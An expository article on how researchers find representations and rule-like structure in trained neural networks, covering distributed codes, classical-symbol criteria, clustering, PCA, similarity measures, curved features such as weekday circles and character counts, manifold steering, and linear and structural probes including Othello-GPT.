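# Finding representations and rules in trained neural networks above the level of single units

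## Units, activation patterns and classical symbols

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple elements, called units or neurons, and the connections between them. Engineers train a network on examples instead of programming it with facts or rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are good. Trained networks often work very well, but they contain only numbers, with no words or instructions. Even so, a network that translates a sentence behaves as if it kept track of who did what to whom, and since the 1980s researchers have tried to find out what inside such networks makes this possible. Much of their work examines patterns of activity over many units rather than single units. Researchers compare these patterns with the symbols in an older theory of the mind, which holds that thinking consists of operations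 on symbols, as in a digital computer. They ask how far the patterns behave like symbols and how far the changes from one pattern to the next follow rules.

### Units, weights and layers

Each unit holds a single number at any moment, its activation. In the basic design, the units form an input layer, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. Every unit does the same small calculation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. It multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection (a positive or negative number) and adds up the products. An activation function then adjusts the sum, for instance by mapping it into the range from 0 to 1, or by setting it to zero unless it passes a threshold. The activation of unit j is therefore a_j = f(Σ w_ij a_i), where a_i is the activation of sending unit i, w_ij is the weight of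 the connection from i to j, and f is the activation function.

Neural networks are usually trained by backpropagation. The algorithm compares the network's output for an example with the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer, and repeats this a very large number of times. When the trained network is used, its weights normally stay fixed, while its activations change with every input. The weights therefore store what the network has learned, and the activations reflect how it processes a particular sentence.

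A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers its units hold at one moment. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. For a layer of three units, this is ordinary three-dimensional space. Distances and angles still make sense with several thousand units, and most of the methods for finding structure rely on them.

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for the vector at each token's position and adds it to that vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and part from a small network of units that works on one position at a time. In a model that writes from left to right, information flows only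 from earlier positions to later ones. In the sentence "cats chase dogs", for example, the vector at "dogs" starts out representing that word alone, but some layers later it can also carry the fact that cats are doing the chasing. After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding divides a network in two at a chosen layer and position. Everything below that point is an upstream system, which turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and everything above it is a downstream system, which turns h(s) into the output. One can then ask what h(s) contributes.

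### Contents spread over many units

The simplest way to represent things in a neural network is to use one unit for each thing. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and contrasted it with a distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

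Suppose that "cats" sets two units to the values (2, 1) and "dogs" sets them to (1, 2), and that a weaker or stronger occurrence of either word scales both values by the same factor. A value of 2 on the first unit could then mean "cats" at normal strength or "dogs" at double strength, and the second unit is ambiguous in the same way, so neither unit alone identifies the word. But the first value minus the second is positive for "cats" and negative for "dogs" at any strength. This subtraction is a weighted sum of the two units, which amounts to reading the activation vector along a direction in the space.

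Hinton and colleagues showed that spreading contents across units in this way can be more exact than a local code. They considered n units that together record the position of a point, where each unit switches on whenever the point falls inside its own circular zone. As the point moves along a line, the pattern of active units changes each time it crosses the edge of a zone, so the number of positions the code can distinguish grows with the number of zones on the line. In a space of k dimensions, that number is proportional to n × r^(k−1), where r is the radius of the zones. Bigger zones therefore give a finer code. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32, although each unit then responds to more things and an observer can learn less from it alone. If many points crowd into the same zones, however, the code can no longer distinguish them.

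Representing several things in one vector is harder. Adding the patterns for "cats" and "dogs" gives (3, 3). Whatever pattern stands for "chase", adding it gives the same total for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", because the two sentences contain the same words. Hinton and colleagues described this difficulty, which they called the binding problem, using two dots on a plane. If one group of units records the dots' horizontal positions and another records their vertical positions, the active units don't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. A network can solve this by reserving a unit for every possible combination, but that takes many units. Hinton and colleagues also described using a separate group of units for each role. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, the network puts the chimpanzee pattern into an "agent" group and the onion pattern into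 a "patient" group. Binding means tying each filler (here, chimpanzees and onions) to its role (agent and patient).

Researchers look for several kinds of structure above the unit level. A direction in activation space may encode one feature, such as being an animal, and some researchers think that networks store more features than they have units by letting these directions overlap (the superposition hypothesis). A region is a part of the space that holds the activations for similar inputs, such as all the verbs. A subspace is a set of directions that an experimenter can read or change separately from the rest, such as the part of a vector that records the grammatical subject. A bound structure combines fillers with roles, so the two sentences about cats and dogs get different representations. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation, so it is the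 natural place to look for something like a rule.

Such a rule need not be exact. *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, a 1988 paper by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, proposed that the numbers in a network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use, and that the network settles into an answer by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel. From a higher level, the network can look as if it is applying hard rules one after another, but Smolensky expected its actual performance to deviate from them. If he was right, researchers who find a rule that fits a network's behaviour also need to find out where it fails.

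### Four properties of a classical symbol

In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* spelled out what the older theory means by symbols. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this link between abilities systematicity and argued that it requires symbols with parts. In their view, networks could have such symbols only by implementing a symbolic machine, a claim disputed by connectionists, the advocates of network models of the mind. Their account yields four properties that an experimenter can look for.

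The theory builds everything from atomic symbols, which are discrete. For example, a mark on a computer's tape either is an A or is not. An activation vector can take intermediate values, such as (1.5, 1.5), which is halfway between cats and dogs in the toy code. The network could still be discrete in effect if its downstream layers treated all points on the same side of the midpoint alike.

Reuse across contexts means that "cats" makes roughly the same contribution to meaning wherever it occurs. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this the principle of compositionality, and allow for exceptions such as "kicked the bucket", where the words do not have their usual meanings. The corresponding test for a network is whether its activation pattern for "cats" as the chaser is related to its pattern for "cats" as the chased.

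Literal constituency is the most demanding of the four. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that both infer A from "A and B". One has a node labelled "A&B" that excites a node labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears, it writes P. On the tape, the symbol for A is physically part of the symbol for "A&B". In the machine with nodes, only the labels have parts, and swapping the labels would not change what the machine does. Spreading each node over many units would not help. The pattern (2, 1), for example, is made up of a 2 and a 1, but neither means anything.

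Giving the network features such as "cats-as-subject" and "dogs-as-object" does not help either. "Cats-as-subject" has no more in common with "cats-as-object" than with any other feature, so nothing in the code explains why a system that has one should have the other. These features also can't distinguish some longer sentences. "Cats chase dogs and owls hunt mice" would activate the same set of features as "cats chase mice and owls hunt dogs".

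The remaining property is processing by structure-sensitive rules. The rule that takes "P&Q" to P applies to anything of that form, however complicated P and Q are, and a rule that takes "X chase Y" to "Y are chased by X" applies to cats, dogs and animals it has not been applied to before. Fodor and Pylyshyn require the structure of the expression to cause the result, so a machine whose behavior only matches the rule does not qualify. They do not require the rule itself to be stored explicitly in the machine, so failing to find a stored rule in a network is no evidence that its processing ignores structure.

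### When an internal state counts as a representation

All of this assumes that the patterns stand for something. People in machine learning often call any internal state of a network a "representation", while philosophers require more than that but disagree on how much. *Use and usability* (2026), a joint paper on the concept across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, concedes that there may be no single concept acceptable even to all its co-authors.

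Harding uses an invented case to show why the loose sense is not enough. BERT, a language model from 2018, judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Right or wrong, this explanation only makes sense if something inside BERT stands for parts of speech and stood for the wrong one here. Harding therefore sets three conditions for representing a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and an activation vector must be able to misrepresent the property for some input.

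Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure of information, mutual information. Between an internal state R and a feature z, it is I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R), where H(z) is the uncertainty about z and H(z|R) is the uncertainty left once R is known. If the subject of a sentence is equally likely to be "cats" or "dogs", the uncertainty is one bit, and a vector that shows which one it is carries one bit of information about the subject. Yetman treats any value above zero as meeting this condition, which is a very low bar. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and mumps, which carries information about measles. A printed map of Toronto also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock.

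The map doesn't represent the ink because nobody who navigates by it does anything that depends on the ink. Yetman breaks the idea of use into several requirements. The system must be able to exploit the information, as a person does when steering by a map but not when mopping up milk with it. Doing so must enable behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state must play a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. The practical test is to alter the state and see whether the behaviour changes in a way that fits the state's supposed content. If a vector is supposed to represent the cats as the chasers, changing it to represent the dogs as the chasers should change the answer to "who is chasing?". If the output turns to gibberish instead, the test shows only that the change disrupted the system.

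Harding ties the verdict to a particular task, while Yetman objects that a map of the city should explain any trip across it, not just the one under study. Harding's version seems safer for interpreting experiments, because an experiment covers only some inputs. The claim that the network also uses the state on other inputs needs separate evidence.

Harding and Yetman disagree mainly about whether a representation must be capable of error. Harding requires this because representations should explain failures as well as successes. Yetman drops the requirement because an accurate map reliably misleads a driver who holds it the wrong way round, while a map that is right only about the highways works well for a driver who stays on them. These examples show that a map's accuracy does not determine whether a trip succeeds. They do not show that a state could be a map of Toronto if it could never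 be wrong about Toronto, which is closer to what Harding's condition concerns. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the condition as redundant for the narrower purpose of deciding when a language model can count as having beliefs.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "information". *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) follows a philosophical usage in which information is always true and only a representation can be false. The statistical measure of information is an average over many inputs, so a vector can carry a great deal of information about parts of speech across a thousand sentences and still misrepresent the part of speech of "waltzes" in one of them.

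### Present, used, and encoded how

A researcher may therefore ask whether information about a feature is present in a network's activations, whether the network uses it, or how the network encodes it. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, a probe, which is a small model trained to read a chosen property from activation vectors, might correctly identify the chaser in every test sentence. This would show that the information is present, but the network might never use it. To show that the network uses the information, an experimenter has to intervene by deliberately changing the internal state and observing the output.

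Even a successful intervention may not show how a network encodes the content. Philosophers call the state that carries the content the vehicle. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory distinguishes what the vehicles are from their format, or how they are structured, and argues that one network may contain several kinds of each. For example, a network might encode the identity of the chaser in a single unit, along a direction, in a group of units reserved for agents, or in some product of a filler and a role.

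The four properties of classical symbols all concern the encoding. A network could give every whole sentence its own unrelated pattern. A probe could still learn which patterns represent sentences with cats as the chaser, and replacing one pattern with another would change the network's answers to match the new sentence. But the network would have no reusable pattern for "cats", so a probe trained on "cats chase dogs" would have no basis for classifying "cats chase mice".

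## Describing the geometry of activations: clusters, components and curves

The simplest way to look for a reusable pattern is to compare the positions of many activation vectors. A researcher runs the trained network on a set of inputs and saves one layer's activation vector for each. These vectors form a cloud of points with too many dimensions to look at directly, so researchers ask which points lie close together, in which directions the cloud is widest, and what shape it has.

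### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering groups points by closeness. It starts with every point as its own cluster and computes the distance between each pair. It then merges the two closest clusters, computes the distance from the new cluster to each of the others, and repeats these two steps until only one cluster remains.

Suppose a layer of two units has the vectors (2, 1) for "cats", (1, 2) for "dogs", (7, 6) for "chase" and (7, 8) for "feed". Hierarchical clustering merges the two nouns first, because they are only about 1.4 apart, and then the two verbs, which are 2 apart. If the distance between two clusters is the average over all pairs of their members, the nouns and verbs join last, at about 7.8. A tree diagram of these mergers has a noun branch and a verb branch. The algorithm uses only the vectors, and the researcher labels the branches after looking at the tree.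 Because the algorithm produces a tree for any set of points, even random ones, a tree is informative only if its branches match a distinction that the algorithm was not given.

An early success came from NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained to turn written English into speech sounds. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. They averaged the hidden activations for each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the k sound, and clustered the averages. Vowels and consonants fell into separate branches, although the network had no "vowel unit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes each category as having its own characteristic pattern across all the hidden units.

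Sejnowski and Rosenberg also compared networks that performed equally well but differed completely in their connection strengths and single-unit responses. Clustering gave similar trees for all of them. This suggests that the trees reflect something about the task that comparing the networks unit by unit would not show.

NETtalk's designers gave it the correct sound for every letter, but the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman wanted to know what a network would learn about language without being given any linguistic categories. He used a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time. After each word, it copies its hidden activations into context units, which feed into the hidden layer along with the next word and so give the network a memory of earlier words. Its only task was to predict the next word. Elman coded each word as a list of zeros with a single 1, which made all words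 equally different from each other, so these codes contained no hint that "cat" resembles "dog".

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, summarises his 1990 experiment, in which he trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words. Clustering the hidden vectors separated nouns from verbs and, within the nouns, animate things from inanimate ones and humans from animals. The prediction task explains these groups, because similar words can follow "cat" and "dog", so the network can predict well by entering similar states after both.

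Words belong to these classes wherever they occur, but they also have properties that depend on their position in a sentence. Elman's example is "window", which is the subject of "the window broke" and the object of "the boy broke the window". Averaging all the vectors for "window" before clustering removes this difference, so a researcher has to follow the network through individual sentences to find it.

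### Principal components and trajectories

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds new axes for the cloud of points. Let h₁, ..., h_N be the recorded vectors and h̄ their mean. PCA computes the covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of units varies together. It then finds the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v for which Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the points along v. The first principal component is the direction with the largest λ. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. A point's coordinate on a component is v · (h − h̄), with v scaled to length one, and plotting two or three of these coordinates gives a picture of the cloud.

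The component with the most variance may not be the most interesting one. In the toy code, for example, "cats" might occur as (2, 1) at normal strength and (6, 3) at triple strength, and "dogs" as (1, 2) and (3, 6). The first component runs along (1, 1) and accounts for 64% of the variance, but it only measures strength. The second runs along (1, −1) and separates cats from dogs. A researcher who kept only the first component would wrongly conclude that the layer did not distinguish the two animals.

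In his 1991 study, Elman used PCA on a network with 70 hidden units and a vocabulary of 23 items. The sentences contained relative clauses, which could be nested, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". Verbs had to agree with their subjects, and some verbs required an object while others could not take one. The network failed to learn these patterns when trained on the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with 10,000 simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in steps to 75%. He then compared its predictions for new sentences with the actual probabilities of each next word. The mean cosine between the predicted and actual probability vectors was 0.852, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

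To predict well, the network had to keep track of grammatical relations between words some distance apart. After "boys who Mary chases", for example, it predicted a verb. "Chases" normally needs an object after it, but here the object, "boys", had already appeared. To see how the hidden layer kept track of these relations, Elman plotted the path of its activation vector from word to word.

The second component recorded whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the paths along this component differed at the first word and came together after the verb, once the subject's number no longer mattered. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and its plural counterpart, the paths stayed apart throughout the relative clause and met only after the main verb. In the plane of the first and third components, subject nouns and object nouns lay in different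 areas, and a verb's position depended on whether it took an object.

Depth of embedding varied along the first and eleventh components. A relative clause traced roughly the same shape as a main clause but shifted to one side, and a relative clause nested inside another was shifted further. After about three levels the pattern degraded, and the network's predictions worsened most where agreement depended on depth.

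The same word therefore has related but different vectors in different roles. This partly satisfies the reuse property of classical symbols, but it is not literal constituency. Elman compared words to the numbers of a combination lock. Each number moves the lock into a new state, and its effect depends on the numbers before it, but the numbers are not physically present in the final state.

Elman did not alter any of these states, so a distinction that is clear in the plots may have no effect on the network's behavior. One likely example is the sentence "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", where the depth of embedding makes no difference to which words can come next. The network could have represented the two relative clauses in the same way, but their states fell in different regions. Elman mentions a similar finding by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, whose recurrent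 network had states that encoded the route by which it had reached them, although the task did not require this. The distinction between singular and plural subjects is more likely to matter, because the network had to preserve that information to get the verbs right. Even so, it could also have encoded the distinction along a direction that Elman did not plot, and used that one instead.

### Comparing one network with another

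The NETtalk result, that networks with different weights can have similar trees, bears on a dispute in philosophy. In a view called state-space semantics, Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a mental state is its position in activation space, so that states with similar content lie close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions in two spaces can only be compared if the spaces have the same axes. If the axes are individual units, no two brains or networks share them. If two axes are the same when they represent the same thing, Churchland has to explain what axes represent before he can explain what positions represent.

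In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered the first half of this objection with an experiment that compared distances instead of positions. Their method presents the same n stimuli to two networks and, within each network, computes the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of stimuli. The correlation between the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances measures how similar the networks are. The method doesn't require units in one network to correspond to units in the other. If a second network swapped the two units of the toy code, "cats" would move to (1, 2) and "dogs" to (2, 1), but every distance would stay the same.

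Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to name the colours of patches, giving them differently coded inputs and different numbers of hidden units. Among networks that had learned the task, the distances between activations for different patches were generally highly correlated from one network to another, which shows that two spaces can be compared without common axes. The result does not show that distances alone determine what the points represent, since twelve evenly spaced points on a circle could stand for either the months or the hours on a clock face. In the experiment, the shared stimuli fixed which point stood for which colour, so the comparison relied partly on information from outside the space.

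Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers now use several measures of the same kind. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares tables of dissimilarities between stimuli. The tables can come from a network, from brain recordings or from people's judgments. In 2019, Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing layers of neural networks. Let X be a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit of the first network, with each column's mean subtracted, and let Y be the same kind of table for the second network. In its linear form,

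CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating either space, or scaling it up or down as a whole, leaves the result unchanged.

A high CKA score can mislead in the same way as the first principal component. Suppose one network uses the toy code with normal and triple strengths, and a second network encodes strength identically, but its second component is uncorrelated with the first network's. The CKA between them is still 0.76, because CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, and strength has the larger variance.

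Researchers have used such comparisons to ask whether separately trained models converge on the same geometry. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues studied models that turn a text into a single vector. They trained a translator between the vector spaces of different models without giving it any pairs of vectors for the same text. The translated vectors closely matched the target model's own, which would be very unlikely unless the two models' vectors were arranged in much the same shape. But such models learn from similar kinds of text, so the match may be due more to their shared data than to a general tendency of networks. Similarity scores and translators also don't show whether either network uses the shared geometry.

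### Circles for days and months

A network's activations often lie along a curve, not just in clusters or along a straight line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) look for features that need more than one dimension. A flat cloud of points might only be a combination of simpler features, so they rule out two cases. In one, the cloud splits into features that vary independently; their example is latitude and longitude. In the other, it splits into features that never occur together, like dog breeds. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either way. A circle passes this test because its two coordinates constrain each other and both are usually active.

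To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. They grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and applied PCA. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The larger Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared on the second and third components because the first component represented intensity, much like strength in the toy code.

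Engels and colleagues then asked whether models use the circles, testing them with prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as it would get by guessing among the days or months. GPT-2 has a very clear circle for weekdays but cannot do arithmetic with it. The circle might still help GPT-2 with other text, but a researcher could not tell from the plot alone.

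In the two models that could do the task, the researchers fitted a plane in which day number α lies at (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), then moved the activation vector's position in that plane from one day to another. They set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts so that backup copies of the original day would not interfere. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as effectively as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect was smaller in later layers because the models had already copied the information to the end of the prompt.

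Engels and colleagues also tested positions that no real day occupies. In one layer of Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle, even when the point was well inside or outside the circle. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction from the centre to identify the day. The planes from the dictionary also worked, so the structure the researchers had found without labels was not an artefact of fitting a circle to the task.

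Other curves have failed such a test. Engels and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 by Hanna and colleagues, who found that the vectors for numbers between 0 and 100 formed a U-shape, but that this shape played no causal role in the model's answers. Plots alone would have given no obvious reason to expect a causal role for the circle but not for the U.

### A curve for counting characters

A language model receives text as tokens, with no direct information about how many letters each contains, but it can still learn to break lines at the right place in text with a fixed line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface. Here it is a curve through activation space along which the number of characters in the current line increases.

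Researchers wrapped a collection of texts at widths from 15 to 150 characters and computed the average activation vector for each character count. These 150 vectors formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. This suggests that the model doesn't simply encode the count along one direction, even though a weighted sum of the activations predicted it very well (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect).

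The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for each count. Fitting 150 distinguishable positions on a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours, and separate directions would take 150 dimensions. The model can bend the line through a few dimensions to keep neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay similar in length. A learned dictionary represents the same curve as ten features, each active over a range of counts. Describing a curve by separate features makes the model look more complicated than it is, and sparse autoencoders have more general difficulties with curved features.

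Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer, which did little harm to the model's predictions except where the next token was a line break. They also edited the model's representation of the character count in a text whose lines could hold 50 characters. The last line had 42 characters so far, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when they made the change only within the six dimensions.

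They also traced how the model uses the curve to detect that a line is nearly full. The model compares the current count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve. Certain attention heads (parts of the attention mechanism that each compare positions separately) rotate the curves relative to each other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is therefore strongest shortly before the end of the line. Several heads use different offsets and together estimate how many characters remain. If the count varied along a single direction, a head could only stretch or shift it, and the product of count and width would keep rising instead of peaking near the limit.

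This comes closer to a rule than anything in Elman's plots. The same rotation works for many different line widths, so the model doesn't need a separate mechanism for each. The rule is still approximate. A probe for the character count was typically off by about 5 characters, and inserting certain characters can disrupt the model's line-break predictions. In records of changes to code, "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the text about aluminum without changing the length of the line, some of the counting heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. If the insertion made the model miscount, as they suggest, this is the kind of error that Harding requires of a representation.

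### Steering along a curve

If a model represents something on a curve, moving its activations in a straight line takes them through regions they normally never occupy. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the model's output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the activation vectors for questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities. When the answer is Friday, for example, the model gives most of the remaining probability to days close to Friday, so the outputs for weekdays form a circle as well.

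Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activation vectors predicted the distances between outputs less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. These correlations only describe the geometry, so Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the model's activations with points on a path from one answer to another.

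When the path followed the curve from Monday, the most likely answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On a straight path, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, adds that the straight path sometimes led to words that aren't days. The researchers measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up, along the path, the distance −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) between the output probabilities p and the nearest point q on the curve of normal outputs. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one. Across all four tasks, the curved path did better by an average factor of 2.8.

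Some of this fits what Engels and colleagues found in Mistral 7B. A straight path between two days on opposite sides of the circle passes near the centre, where the angle around the centre changes very quickly. If that angle determines the day, the day should jump there, although this would not explain why words other than days appear.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They started from a path along the curve of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The fit was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line. They searched only within 32 of the dimensions in which they had fitted the activation curve, so they could not have found a very different solution elsewhere in the layer.

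These interventions show that the curve affects the output, but they show less about how the model arrives at its answers. The activations came from layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where one would expect them to resemble the coming output anyway. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not manipulate intermediate steps of a computation. The character count is better evidence of how a model arrives at its answers, because the count is never part of the output and the model has to compare it with something else before using it.

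Similar caution applies to another of their experiments, in which they trained a network to predict the next video frame of a car on a hill. Distances along the activation and output curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But they calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from distances between the activations, so a close match is unsurprising. The predicted frames are more convincing, because the car moved smoothly up the hill when the activations followed the curve, but blurred and then jumped when they followed a straight line.

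They also tested a structure that the model could not have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the language model a long sequence of the words visited by a random walk on the grid. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet with the same layout as the grid. Moving the activations along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted horizontal position and left the vertical position nearly the same, and moving them along the other direction did the reverse.

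In all these cases the researchers already knew the order of the days or the layout of the grid, and used it to fit the curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) addresses steering along curves without such labels. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether a curve exists for concepts with no obvious order, such as a model's tendency to refuse requests.

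## Reading out information with trained decoders

Clustering and principal components need no labels, but a property that a network uses may not show up clearly in either. A more direct approach is to choose a property and train a probe to predict it from the activation vectors.

### Linear probes

A linear probe gives each possible answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For an activation vector h, the probability of answer k is

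p(k | h) = exp(a_k · h + b_k) / Σ_m exp(a_m · h + b_m),

where a_k holds the weights for answer k, b_k is its constant, and the sum runs over all the answers.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained such a probe to recognise parts of speech. They ran 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text, through ELMo, a language model from 2018, and paired each word's vector with one of 45 labels. Training adjusted the probe's weights to raise the probability of the correct labels and left ELMo unchanged. Because a probe can memorise its training examples, they tested it on other sentences, where the linear probe got 97.2% of the labels right.

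In the toy code for "cats" and "dogs", a probe could use the weights (1, −1). PCA ranked this direction second, but a probe is trained only to separate the two words, so it can find the direction however little the activations vary along it.

A probe with hidden layers of its own can find patterns that no weighted sum can, but its success is weaker evidence about the network than a linear probe's. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activation vectors preserve everything in the sentence, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. It could learn the grammar during its own training. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so when it succeeds, the information must already be in a form that needs little further computation. The network's own units also compute weighted sums, so the next layer could extract the same information in one step. When a linear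 probe fails, the network may still hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### A probe for parse trees

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for a whole parse tree instead of a label for each word. In a dependency tree, every word except the root depends on another word. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns depend on "chase", so "cats" is one step from "chase" and two steps from "dogs".

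The probe is a matrix B that maps the model's vectors into a new space. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) gives the squared distance between words i and j in that space as

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖².

Training adjusts B to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the numbers of steps in the annotated trees. The same B is used for every sentence, so the probe can't store a separate tree for each one.

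An example shows why the distances are squared. Suppose B sends "chase" to (0, 0), "cats" to (1, 0) and "dogs" to (0, 1). The squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, as in the tree. Ordinary distances could only match these numbers if "chase" lay halfway between the nouns, which is impossible when a verb has three dependents, because the verb can't be halfway between every pair of them. With squared distances, each link in the tree can have length 1 and its own direction at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two words is then the number of links between them.

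The map B is necessary because the vectors encode much besides syntax, as *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) explains, and raw distances would reflect all of it. B can discard most directions, and the rest form a syntactic subspace. To get a tree for a new sentence, researchers use Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly links the nearest word not yet in the tree. These links have no direction, so a second probe estimates each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its mapped vector. Hewitt and Manning used this method to recover much of the annotated tree structure from ELMo and BERT, and *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses it to track how the trees build up from layer to layer.

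This finding is stronger than a set of labels because one geometrical rule covers sentences of any shape. But "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same pattern of distances and depths, with the verb at the root and a noun on either side, so even a perfect structural probe would not show who is chasing whom. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) addresses this with a probe that also uses the direction from one mapped word to another to identify the type of link. Tensor product probes make a more specific assumption, that the vectors are sums of fillers multiplied by roles.

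### Othello-GPT and the choice of variables

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another disc of the player's own colour, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to extend lists of moves with legal ones. It received only the moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether it had still learned to track the board.

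The researchers trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer predicted the board with high accuracy. The researchers also changed the activations to represent a different board, and in some situations this controlled which moves the model predicted. At that point the evidence suggested that Othello-GPT represented the board nonlinearly.

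In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by its colour. With these labels, linear probes reached an accuracy above 99% from the end of the fourth layer onwards, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Nanda and colleagues could also control the model's predictions with simple vector arithmetic along the directions they had found.

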